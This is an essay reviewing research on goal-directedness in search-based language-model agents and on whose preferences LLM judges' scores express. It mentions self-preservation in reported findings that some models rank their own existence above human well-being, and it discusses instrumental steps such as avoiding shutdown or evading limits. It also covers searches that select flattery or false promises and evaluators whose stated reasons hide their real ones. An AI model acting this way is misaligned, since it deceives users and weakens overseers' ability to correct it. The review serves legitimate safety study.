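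On this view, a system can be an agent without search. Orseau and colleagues point out that AlphaGo's move-suggesting network plays Go well without any tree search. Describing the network mechanically takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. GPT-4's weights are harder to describe this way because no single goal predicts their output across all prompts. The search program is simplest to predict from its few lines of code, so it counts as a device.

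MacDermott and colleagues (2024) built a related measure. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), it is based on how well an assumed utility function (a score for how much an agent prefers each outcome) predicts behavior. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that such measures mix up goal-directedness with ability. Search made GPT-4 much more successful at the Game of 24, so assuming that it was trying to make 24 predicted its behavior far better. But GPT-4 may be trying just as hard when it fails using a chain of thought, in whatever sense it tries at all.

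Kenton and colleagues object instead that Orseau's method uses only a system's actual behaviour, so it could classify the rock in the pipe as an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) defends studying systems, including thermostats, "as if" they were agents, even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack something important. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and doubts that anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle, because a system usually has many interpretations as an agent and nobody has to adopt any of them.

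Here is how the three definitions apply:

| Definition | Weights | Search program | Whole Game of 24 solver | Whole web agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a high score on an explicit objective | Unknown | No | Yes | Yes |
| Would adapt if its actions had different effects | Not without new information in the prompt | No | Only if someone changes the prompts | Yes, during a task |
| Easiest to predict as pursuing a goal | Depends on the prompt | No | Yes, unless one knows the code | Yes, as far as it's competent |

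Kenton and colleagues mention a stricter standard, proposed by Ngo in 2020, that requires self-awareness, planning, choice based on consequences, scale, coherence and flexibility. Both systems plan and make choices based on predicted or observed results, but nothing in their design gives them self-awareness or a concern with large-scale, long-term outcomes.

### Why a predictor might have no goals about the world

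*FAQ*, an online essay, makes a detailed case that a language model can be very capable without wanting anything from the world. Its author calls this "goal agnosticism" and sets two conditions for it:

- Someone who samples the system's behavior at random has a negligible chance of getting a dangerously capable optimizer that resists correction. Negligible means far below 0.1%, more like the chance of guessing a text from its cryptographic fingerprint.
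- Nobody can describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. Its best description is an agent whose utility function covers only which output it gives to which input.

A machine with a two-position switch shows why the essay needs both conditions. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it tries to cause as much harm as possible. It has no unconditional preferences, because its behavior depends on the switch, but half its settings are disastrous. A language model's prompt is also a switch, with an astronomical number of positions, and very few of them produce anything like that harmful behavior.

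The argument for the second condition comes from training. A model might learn to predict both ordinary chess players and players of antichess, in which the aim is to lose all one's pieces. If the antichess preference influences its predictions in a chess game, the model predicts the wrong move and training weakens that influence. Each preference ends up tied to its own context. As training adds other games, novels, computer code and laboratory records, almost no preference about the world would still improve prediction in every context.

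The usual way of training a language model to predict text does not reward it for steering the text toward passages that are easy to predict. To steer this way, the model would have to give some token a slightly wrong probability now to make later tokens easier to predict. Training penalizes the wrong probability immediately and gives no credit for the later gain. A system rewarded for its total number of correct predictions over a long episode would get that credit, so this argument does not apply to every kind of predictor.

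Such a model can still write the words of a scheming character. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, by the same author, distinguishes goal-seeking in the text a model produces from goal-seeking by the model itself. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes a compatible view, that a system is an agent only if it acts well with respect to a goal as well as updating its beliefs rationally.

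The argument applies to models trained only to predict, and few models in use are. *FAQ* says that ChatGPT and Claude 2 had probably moved slightly away from goal agnosticism, because training had made the helpful assistant's values less dependent on the prompt. It considers heavy reinforcement learning with rare, distant rewards a bigger risk, since such rewards barely constrain how the model reaches them. Reasoning models like DeepSeek-R1 are trained mainly on whether the final answer is right, which is closer to this riskier kind of training. So the argument supports goal agnosticism better for the models of 2023 than for those of 2026.

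In the discussion under the essay, the author also concedes that combining several goal-agnostic systems, or adding simple code around one, may or may not produce a goal-agnostic system. A thermostat is goal-agnostic, in an uninteresting way, until someone sets it to a temperature such as 72 degrees. By the same reasoning, a tree search has no goal until its blank evaluation prompt is filled in, for example with a question about reaching 24. A reader suggested a tree search with a blank evaluation function as an example of goal agnosticism. The author thought a version of it might qualify, but warned that someone could fill the blank badly, and that a system built to search over states of the world differs from a plain language model from the start.

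*Using predictors in corrigible systems* recommends calling the predictor from ordinary software, whose guarantees people can check, and says this software doesn't need an argmax, the operation of picking whatever scores highest. The solver uses an argmax when it keeps the five states that the model scored highest. Tree search therefore adds the component that this version of the predictor view would leave out, and adds it in the program, which the argument about training doesn't cover.

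### Agency from glue code

The opposing case considers the whole system, not just the model. *Steering systems*, another online essay, describes systems by how well they choose actions that lead toward specified outcomes, and by what those outcomes are. The chess program Stockfish steers toward checkmate. A single completion from a language model probably doesn't steer anything outside its text, but a script that chains completions together and connects them to other software can. Training GPT-4 took hundreds of engineers and millions of dollars, while one developer can write the script. The essay concludes that most of the agency comes from this "glue code", even though most of the effort went into the model.

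To make the point, its author sketches a tree search over states of the world.

1. A pruning heuristic looks at the current state and picks a few actions worth exploring. It also decides whether to carry each one out or only simulate it.
2. A world modeller predicts the state that each action leads to, and which actions will be available there. If the system has carried out the action, the modeller can use what happened.
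3. An evaluation function scores the new state.
4. A few lines of code repeat the process from there, and halt everything once a state scores above a target.

Each part of the system can be a neural network, a conventional program or a person, and no part has to want the outcome. For example, a person paid to rate world states needn't know what the ratings are for. But the assembled system still selects actions because they lead to high-scoring worlds. According to the essay, the system could become dangerous when somebody installs a better world modeller, gives the system more time to run or tries a careless evaluation function, even if no part becomes deceptive or acquires goals.

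Systems with these parts now exist on a small scale. *WebSynthesis* (2025) combines a model that proposes web actions, one that predicts the next page and one that scores progress. It runs Monte Carlo tree search over the predicted pages, and developers use the results as training data. *WebWorld* (2026) chooses web actions by simulating their results and carrying out the highest-rated one. It can look five steps ahead when it describes pages in ordinary language, but only two when it uses full page code. More elaborate search, including Monte Carlo search, added little, and the paper concludes that its world model is more useful for producing training data. The sudden improvement that the essay warns about hasn't appeared in these systems, but this doesn't refute the essay, which assumes parts at least as good as a person.

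The claim about glue code has a weak point. The essay also says that most of the system's ability comes from the pruning heuristic, which must come up with plans for reaching a high-scoring world. With unlimited computing power and a perfect world model, the heuristic could be very simple, but a real system depends on a good one. If one part does the planning, it's odd to credit a short script with most of the agency. The essay answers that asking a person or a model for ten plans doesn't give them the aim that the plans serve. That seems right, since the same heuristic would write plans for a different evaluation function. It would be more exact to say that the arrangement of the parts directs their abilities toward a goal.

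Read this way, the two essays are mostly compatible, because *FAQ* makes a claim about the weights and *Steering systems* makes one about the whole system. They disagree mainly about what people will build. *FAQ* predicts that users will avoid strict maximizers, which tend to give useless results when a goal is badly specified. *Steering systems* points out that a single careless researcher could still build one.

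### Searching over conversations

A forum post, *Proposal*, suggests building such an agent on purpose to study it. A plain predictive language model talks with a person, who gives it a score at the end, and a Monte Carlo tree search picks the messages that should lead to the highest score.

The number of possible messages is enormous, so the method in the post first compresses them with an entropy code, which gives short codes to probable texts and long codes to improbable ones. A message with probability 1/8 takes about 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about 10. The moves in the search are symbols of the code, so random moves decode into the kind of messages the model would normally write. The search predicts the person's replies the same way, using random moves in the code. The model also estimates the final score during the search.

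The design imitates AIXI, a theoretical agent that nobody can run. AIXI considers every computable way the world might work, gives the simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. In the proposal, the language model makes the predictions and the tree search chooses the action. The agent was meant to be easier to reason about than a model trained on human preferences because its goal would be plainly stated. It would plan across a whole conversation. If the person scored each message separately, it would plan only for the next score.

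One commenter wrote that the system would be dangerous if it worked. Another disagreed because it navigates only "text space", not the real world. A third replied that text had been enough to produce GPT-3, and that models which also see or control robots might benefit from the same methods. The second commenter answered that this reply addressed how impressive language models are, not what this particular system searches over.

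The second commenter is right that every move in the search is text, but the search selects text for its predicted effect on a person, and the score is that person's judgement. If flattery or a false promise would raise the final score, that counts in favour of selecting it. In the Game of 24, by contrast, the score is about whether some numbers can make 24 and doesn't depend on anyone's reaction. The fact that a search moves through text therefore doesn't settle the question, because it can still select for effects outside the text.

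The conversation agent plans using the language model's predictions of the user, which can be wrong about the real person. The post also raises the possibility that, if the text claims powerful aliens will decide the reward, the model may predict that a search program wrote that text. It isn't clear what the agent would then do.

### Testing the goal

The system's preference for 24 comes from a prompt, which the model has to interpret, and a rule in the code, rather than from the weights. Replacing 24 with 25 in the prompts makes the same weights and code pursue the new target, so a good state might have 5, 5 and 15 left instead of 5, 5 and 14. A designer can also reverse the search without changing any prompt, by making "impossible" count for 20 and "sure" for 0.001. GPT-4 would give the same evaluations, but the program would keep the states rated "impossible".

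This doesn't show that the weights contain no preferences. A person will also switch from 24 to 25 on request, and may still care about being paid. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their tests, which measure how a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Training may have given the model background aims, such as being harmless or keeping answers short, that compete with that goal.

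The solver's goal also ends with the puzzle. The program discards the tree, and the model starts the next puzzle with the same weights and no record of the last one. Koh and colleagues' agent keeps its goal for one task. This makes the familiar worries about self-protection and resource gathering less pressing, because those help a system only if it has something left to do afterwards. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to switch goals and still count as an agent, provided it switches rarely. A solver that gets a new prompt every minute doesn't fit that condition well, unless its goal is described as pursuing whatever its prompt specifies.

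Training can make a goal last beyond a single search. *TreeFlex* (2026) describes an agent that learns to navigate its own search tree through reinforcement learning, with each complete search as one sample. What worked in one search can then change the weights used in the next.

The scores also differ in what they are about. The solver's scores are about numbers, and those in Yao and colleagues' writing task are about the text itself. The web agent's scores are about the state of a website, as far as its screenshots show it. In *Steering systems*, the scores are about states of the whole world.

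Both systems also take instrumental steps, which are actions that are useful only for what they make possible. The solver takes them constantly, since 13 − 9 = 4 is useful only as a step toward 24. The web agent's evaluator rewards them too when it rates a state as "on the way to success". People who worry about AI agents are usually worried about more general instrumental steps, such as acquiring resources or avoiding being switched off, which would help with almost any goal. The solver can't take these because it can only do arithmetic, but a web agent might be able to, for example by opening a second account to get around a limit. A search would select that step if the evaluator rated the result highly.

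These steps differ from both kinds of goal-seeking described in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*. Neither the model proposing steps nor any character in its text has to favor 13 − 9 as a way to reach 24. The search program keeps that step because the model predicts that later steps can reach 24. Search adds this selection to the whole system without changing the model's weights.

By these tests, the solver has a goal in roughly the sense that a route planner has a destination. The web agent is closer to what people usually mean by an agent, because its scores concern outcomes and it responds to the results of its actions. But it would have many of the same features without search if it could observe results and choose again.

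### How goal-directed are the models themselves?

Recent measurements have looked at language models without a search program around them. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and capabilities for a given goal. If $R$ is the average result, $R_0$ the result of acting at random and $R^*$ the result the model could get by fully using its abilities, then

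$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R^* - R_0}$$

Suppose choosing two blocks at random gives a 15 cm tower, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and the model builds a 16.5 cm tower. The model gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model with weak abilities can score 1 and still do badly, because the score measures only how fully it uses the abilities it has.

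To estimate $R^*$, the researchers tested each part of a task separately. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower after measuring the blocks with a noisy instrument, with no limit on the number of measurements. In others, it had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random mistakes and irrelevant text added. The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the most recent dated from early 2025.

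Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but built a poor tower without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still performed well below what its abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the measure of goal-directedness captures a fairly stable property.

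Everitt and colleagues didn't test tree search, though they suggest it as future work. They also cite an earlier study in which tree search helped even less than chain-of-thought prompting on altered goal-oriented tasks. Still, their equal-towers task requires a model to think of arrangements, evaluate them and pick the best, which is what a search program makes a model do. A program that always prompts the model for three evaluations will get three, even if the model would have stopped after one on its own. The combined system could therefore pursue a goal more persistently than the model does alone, but the added persistence would come from the code and wouldn't show that the model had become more inclined to persist.

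Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it moved through grid mazes with the whole map in view. It chose an optimal move 97% of the time on 7×7 grids and 79% of the time on 15×15 grids. Rotating or mirroring a maze made no significant difference, so the model didn't depend on a familiar layout.

They then tested whether the model takes instrumental steps only when needed. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In a third maze, which had two equally short routes, it took the one with a useless key 67% of the time and reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key (71.4% against 75.5%). Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress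 because of how games work.

Fetching a key is weak evidence of planning unless tests show that the model also ignores keys it doesn't need. The same is true in a tree search that uses the same weights to propose and evaluate moves. If the model tends to fetch keys it doesn't need, it may also overrate positions with a key, and the search would then reinforce the habit.

The researchers also trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the model's representation of the maze from its internal activations. The probes recovered the contents of about 70% of the squares and located the model and its goal only roughly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real map were right on the map the probes recovered, so many failures may come from an inaccurate internal map rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of this agreement is chance, because up to half of all moves on an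 open grid can be best moves. Another probe correctly predicted all of the model's first five moves 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

These results suggest that the model contains some information about its coming actions before an outside program does any search. They don't show that the model uses that information, because changing activations in a single layer had no effect on its choices. They also weaken any sharp contrast between a text predictor without goals and a search program that supplies them. According to Arghal and colleagues' summary, *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more generally that behavioral measures of goal-directedness fail when goals are vague, when the agent is uncertain or when several agents interact.

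### Reading the goal and replacing it

People should be able to read and change the goal of a search if it is written in a prompt and a few lines of code. Yao and colleagues make part of this claim when they write that Tree of Thoughts makes a model's decisions easier to interpret and gives people more opportunity to align them, because its reasoning is in readable language rather than token probabilities. They also warn that such systems could be harmful once they interact with the outside world.

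*Paying the corrigibility tax* takes the design from *Steering systems* and tries to make it corrigible, meaning that its operators can correct it or shut it down. The changes affect nearly every part:

- The evaluation function should be as simple as possible, with an upper and a lower limit, and should mostly say pass or fail. Many states should pass, so that the search has no need to look for extreme ones.
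- The program should find several different plans that are good enough and choose among them at random. (This resembles the quantilizer, which also limits how hard a system maximizes.)
- The pruning heuristic should explain each choice in writing, with its probabilities. A second model checks these, and people check samples of both models' work.
- Operators can inspect a state and overrule its score, and the program can pause to ask them for advice.

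These changes slow the system down, and a pass-or-fail evaluator works only for tasks that someone can specify precisely in advance. The author expects the result to be much less capable than the original, which is the "tax" of the title. The plan also assumes that none of the parts pursues goals of its own.

People can fully trust only part of what they read in a search tree. If the program kept a state with a score of 41 and dropped one with a score of 3, the scores caused that decision, because the code only compares them. But the tree may not show why the first state scored 41. The evaluator may write a paragraph before it answers "sure", but that paragraph doesn't necessarily state what produced the answer.

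In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude example questions whose right answer was always option A. The models were then more likely to choose A on new questions, and their explanations gave other reasons for it without mentioning the pattern. An evaluator could likewise score a branch for one reason and state another. Its written reasoning may also leave out information in the network's activations, like the early signs of failure that Ruan and colleagues found in those of an agent.

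*Paying the corrigibility tax* seems to anticipate this. It asks for models whose internals people can interpret well enough to see how the models arrived at their probabilities and scores. A readable transcript alone wouldn't meet that requirement.

Replaceability is more reliable than readability because people can test it. They can overwrite a score, rerun the program from the same tree and see whether it takes a different branch. They can also give the same states to a different evaluator and look for disagreements. Neither test depends on the model describing itself correctly. But a new evaluator can only choose among the branches it is given, so replacing the evaluator won't fix a fault shared by all of the proposer's suggestions.

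Both advantages also depend on keeping the evaluator separate. A reasoning model that searches within its own chain of thought has no stored score to overwrite. When an agent is trained to steer its own tree, as in *TreeFlex*, the choice of branch is determined by the weights instead of readable code.

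## Whose preferences do the self-scores express?

In Yao and colleagues' creative writing task, GPT-4 wrote plans, voted on them, wrote passages from the winning plan and voted on those. It then graded the finished passages for coherence from 1 to 10. Across 100 sets of four random sentences, passages from the search averaged 7.56, compared with 6.93 for chain of thought and 6.19 for passages written without a plan. Some of the researchers also compared search passages with chain-of-thought passages without knowing which was which. They preferred the search passage in 41 pairs and the chain-of-thought passage in 21, and found 38 pairs about equally coherent.

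When the researchers compared the methods, they defined "better" as "more coherent", but the criterion used during the search was much vaguer. The voting prompt told GPT-4 to pick the choice "most promising for the instruction", and the instruction asked for a coherent passage with four fixed closing lines. Neither specified whether the passage should be funny or sad, plain or ornate, so those choices depended on GPT-4's votes.

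The grades alone can't establish that the search improved the writing, because GPT-4 both chose the passages by vote and graded them. If it favors passages that end on a tidy moral, it would select them and then grade them highly. The human comparison is a partial check. Among the 62 pairs where the researchers had a preference, a split as uneven as 41 to 21 would arise by chance less than 2% of the time. But the readers were a few people who had worked on the method, and they compared only coherence. GPT-4 could also raise its grades without any search. When it rewrote unplanned passages up to five times each, stopping once it judged the result perfectly coherent, the average grade rose from 6.19 to 7.67.

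### Are the scores preferences at all?

A preference between two plans should not depend on irrelevant details, such as the order in which the plans are listed. Early models often failed this test. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to choose the better of two news summaries, then swapped the order. GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%.

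Newer models are less sensitive to the order of the answers. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models from nine developers as judges, and measured how often 16 of them changed their verdict when the two answers were swapped. The median was 9% of pairs on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared, and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one answer is objectively better. Repeating a question with the answers in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B was almost perfectly repeatable, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, yet it favored the answer in one position about 69% of the time.

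With random sampling, the verdict can change even when the prompt doesn't favor either position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common one, and the figure was over 20% for more than a quarter of the questions. Setting the temperature to zero cut the average to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. The judges also picked winners even though, when they rated each answer separately on a ten-point scale, the average difference was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other.

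Taking more votes helps find a model's most common choice, but slowly. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of three votes matched the 50-vote majority about 90% of the time, and it took 11 votes to reach 95%. On the less stable questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes. Five plans that one model writes from one prompt are probably close in quality, so the five votes in the writing task may often have been too few to find GPT-4's most common choice.

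Judgments also depend on how the prompt is worded. Yagubyan wrote two judging prompts with the same meaning and tried them on ten questions with both judges. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gives a more extreme example, though it involves choices rather than ratings. It tested 82 models on a voting dilemma that set individual interests against those of a group. The models chose the cooperative option in 4.3% of responses under one description and in 68.8% under a logically equivalent one.

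A judge's preferences can also form a cycle. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can represent its choices, and the winner depends on which pairs it compares. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for such cycles in judgements of three models' answers, averaging over both orders of presentation. GPT-4-Turbo produced them on 4.0% of instructions when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when they were similar. GPT-3.5-Turbo produced them on 21% to 23% in every case, only slightly below the 25% expected from tossing a coin for each pair.

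The better judges have something like preferences, at least between candidates that clearly differ. When candidates are close, the choice depends more on order, wording and chance. A tree search produces many close comparisons because its branches come from the same model working on the same problem.

### Do models have consistent values?

A separate line of research asks models directly which outcomes they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew on 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models many pairs of these and required an answer of A or B. They then fitted a utility function, treating each outcome as having an average utility and some random variation around it. If $d$ is the gap between two outcomes' average utilities and $v$ is the sum of their variances, the model should choose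 the outcome with the higher average with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{v}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ converts the result to a probability using the normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time.

Larger models' choices fitted such a function better, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that values emerge in language models in a meaningful sense. Some of those values were disturbing, such as when a model ranked its own existence above human well-being.

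Part of this consistency may come from the method. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so a model that always picks the first option looks indifferent instead of confused. Requiring an answer also hides cases where a model has no clear preference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they did so in 48% to 100% of their stated preferences. Mazeika and colleagues' result still needs explaining because random choices would not produce a stable ranking, but a slight preference is enough to produce one.

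*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) replicated the consistency and tested whether it affects anything else. For seven models, the fitted utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who didn't see the promised outcome preferred the entry written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the prompt stressed the importance of a good performance, judges preferred the resulting entry 76.8% of the time, so the models were capable of writing better.

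Zhou and Ackerman conclude that a consistent ranking is no evidence that the preferred outcomes motivate a model. This offers limited reassurance about tree search, because preferences can affect the search without motivating the model. The search program requires the model to choose, as the researchers did, and then acts on the answer. A slight leaning that has no effect on how a model normally writes can therefore decide which plan becomes a story. Forcing a choice makes these experiments a doubtful measure of values, but they imitate a vote in a search fairly well because that vote is also forced.

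### Who could the preferences belong to?

If the scores contain some consistent ranking, it could come from several places. The possible owners predict different things when someone changes part of the system:

| Possible owner | What should change the ranking | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| The person who wrote the evaluation prompt | A new criterion | New wording for the same criterion, or a different model |
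| The judge the prompt describes | A new persona | New tuning, or another model that can play the same part |
| The developer and its raters | New tuning | A new persona |
| The authors of the training text | Different training text | New tuning |
| The model itself | A different model | A new persona or new wording |
| Nobody | Reordering, rewording or asking again | A new criterion, beyond the effect of any rewording |

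These aren't exclusive, and most of the evidence comes from models judging finished text outside a search. It still rules out some simple answers.

### The prompt writer and the judge in the prompt

The prompt writer's influence is clearest when the prompt names a target. For example, replacing 24 with 25 in the puzzle prompt changes which states score well. In the writing task, the researchers asked for coherence and the search produced passages that people found more coherent, so the preference for coherence is plausibly theirs. A preference for a sad story over a funny one can't be theirs, because they never expressed a view on it. When Yagubyan reworded a prompt, the verdicts changed in ways no one intended.

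A prompt can also ask what a particular person would want. The score is then a forecast about that person, who could confirm or correct it. But these forecasts may contradict each other. If a model estimates that someone would pay $8 for a mug and $3 for a pen, it should also estimate that the person would swap the mug for the pen plus $5. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested for this kind of agreement and concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarizes the models' answers. Two reasonable ways of asking about the same person could therefore lead a search down different branches.

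Perhaps the scores belong to whichever judge the prompt makes the model imitate. The best evidence comes from *EigenBench* by Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), which measures how well models live up to a written set of values, such as kindness or conservatism. Models answer questions from the forum Reddit, and other models judge which of two answers fits the values better, without knowing who wrote them. A matrix $T$ records how much trust each judge's choices give to each model, and the final scores $t$ satisfy

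$$t = tT$$

This gives more weight to judges that score well themselves. Suppose model A gives 60% of its trust to itself and 40% to B, while B gives 30% to A and 70% to itself. Counting both judges equally would give A a score of 0.45 and B 0.55. The weighted scores are 0.43 and 0.57, because B's higher score gives its judgments more weight. The method assumes that a model that behaves kindly is also a good judge of kindness.

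Chang and colleagues gave five models five personas, including a utilitarian, a Taoist and a corporate one. On kindness, the persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the model explained 21%. The 79% is all the variance that the model alone doesn't explain, so it includes cases where one model plays a persona better than another. The scores were given to the personas' answers, so the 79% also mostly reflects how the personas wrote.

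In a second experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku played 20 historical figures, and Chang and colleagues summarized each figure's judgements by two weights, one for each of two features of the answers. The weights varied, but all of them were positive, so the figures broadly agreed about which answers were kinder. The real people would probably have disagreed more. A persona does change the standard a model applies, but part of that standard stays the same across personas.

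### The people behind the training

GPT-4's voting prompt named no persona, so the judge was presumably the default assistant, whose character comes largely from tuning. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to US opinion polls with those of 60 demographic groups. Models trained only to predict text tended to be closest to people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models that had also learned from human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthier people. Asking a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only somewhat closer to that group's. This fits the idea that raters and developers influence a model in ways that a persona doesn't remove, although answering an opinion poll is very different from voting on story plans.

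Experiments that change the tuning directly support the same conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and its political biases shrank, including in scenarios the training hadn't covered. If the rankings expressed only the preferences of the people who wrote the original training text, a relatively small amount of later training shouldn't have changed them so easily.

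But models from one developer don't all judge by the same standard. Yagubyan's two judges both came from OpenAI, and their majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of 29 questions. A developer also may not endorse what its training produced, and the models that ranked themselves above people are an example. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews evidence that judges favor answers from their own model family and from models that behave similarly, a preference a developer might well want to remove.

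Several researchers have proposed that judges give higher scores to text they find easy to predict. If so, the people who wrote the training text could influence the scores through familiarity. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea using selections with no writing style to recognize. Ten models each chose 20 story ingredients from a list of 200, 30 times. A simple classifier could identify the model from its choices 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. All ten models then rated all the selections without knowing who had made them.

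If familiarity raised scores, models should have preferred their own selections. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. But the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time. This is evidence against the claim that familiar ideas raise scores. Familiar phrasing might still raise them, but this comparison couldn't test that because the selections contained none of the models' own phrasing.

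Another reason not to treat the scores as the preferences of the people who wrote the training text is that those people disagree with one another, and voting hides the disagreement. Suppose each of a model's votes has a 60% chance of favoring a sad ending over a happy one, roughly matching its training text. A majority of five votes would choose the sad ending 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 votes about 98% of the time. More votes make the search more consistent, but less like the mixture of people the model learned from.

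### The model's preference for its own work

If the preferences belong to the model itself, one might expect it to favor its own work. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 write and judge summaries of news articles, and found that each tended to prefer its own. When two models each prefer their own summary to the other's, they can't both be right. GPT-4 could also pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Training models to recognize their own writing better made them favor it more, which suggested that recognition was a cause of the preference.

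*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, a later paper by Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025; not the group that measured how accurate a search's judge must be), tested whether models' preference for their own answers was justified. It used mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. In mathematics comparisons with exactly one right answer, when the largest Qwen2.5 model preferred its own answer, that answer was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong, the model still preferred it 86% of the time.

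That could be because the model favors its own answers, or because it can't judge problems it can't solve. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer. A judge that favors its own answers should then choose the wrong answer less often. But across repeats of four earlier experiments, about 90% of the apparent self-preference remained when none of the answers was the judge's own. Some of it did depend on the answer being the judge's own. The largest Qwen2.5 model was 20 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong math answers than for another model's, though this comes from only 20 problems. On news summaries, GPT-4 was less likely to choose its own inferior summaries than those of other models.

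Telling the judge who produced the work has a clearer effect. Chae and colleagues described the same selection either as the judge's own or as another language model's. All ten models scored it higher when told it was their own, by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. The selection's actual source had no significant effect. With research proposals, the same label raised scores for novelty and lowered them for feasibility. Panickssery and colleagues had earlier found that, on one of their two sets of articles, swapping the labels made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prefer the summary wrongly labelled as theirs. A preference that follows the label regardless of who wrote the text looks more like part of the role set up by the prompt than a preference for the model's own work.

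Self-preference would leave a tree search's ranking of branches largely unchanged, because the same model usually writes every branch and favoring its own writing would raise every score. It also can't explain why the search beat chain of thought in the writing task, since GPT-4 wrote both sets of passages. It matters more when a program compares scores with a fixed threshold. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, selections averaged about 4.9 when labelled as the judge's own and 4.5 when labelled as another model's. A search that pruned everything below 4.7 would keep the average selection only if it was labelled as the judge's own.

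The 21% of variance that persisted across personas in EigenBench is better evidence that some preferences belong to the model. Chang and colleagues call it a disposition, but it could partly be skill, because a model that writes well might seem kinder in every persona. EigenBench also can't separate the model's influence from that of the people who trained it, since changing the model also changes the developer, training text and raters. Researchers would have to vary one of these at a time and see how the votes change. Even if the preferences came from training, they could still be the model's own, as people's tastes are their own even when they come from upbringing. Whether that comparison is fair depends on whether a model has interests of its own, which its votes can't establish.

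### When nobody chose

Some choices don't express anyone's preferences in any useful sense. If plan A wins because the program listed it first, no prompt writer, rater or character wanted that. Randomizing the order and taking more votes removes much of this effect, leaving whatever bias the votes share.

A shared leaning could still be a preference for something irrelevant. Length was once the obvious candidate, because early studies found that judges favored longer answers. But Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges with a single prompt and found that the correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for all of them. So the stable part of a modern judge's ranking probably reflects more than length. But a designer who averages enough votes to separate two nearly equal plans may only be measuring a leaning of 51 to 49 precisely, and then following it every time.

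### Tasks with and without a checkable goal

Whose preferences the scores express matters much less when a task has a checkable goal. In the Game of 24, the scores forecast whether the remaining numbers can make 24, so if two evaluators disagree about 4, 4 and 10, one of them is mistaken. As evaluators improve, their scores should become more alike, because they are all predicting the same fact.

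Norman and colleagues' results show how differently the two kinds of judgement have developed. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the labels, leaving out pairs that people had called a tie:

| Judge | Matches people's preferences (MT-Bench) | Picks the objectively better answer (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% |
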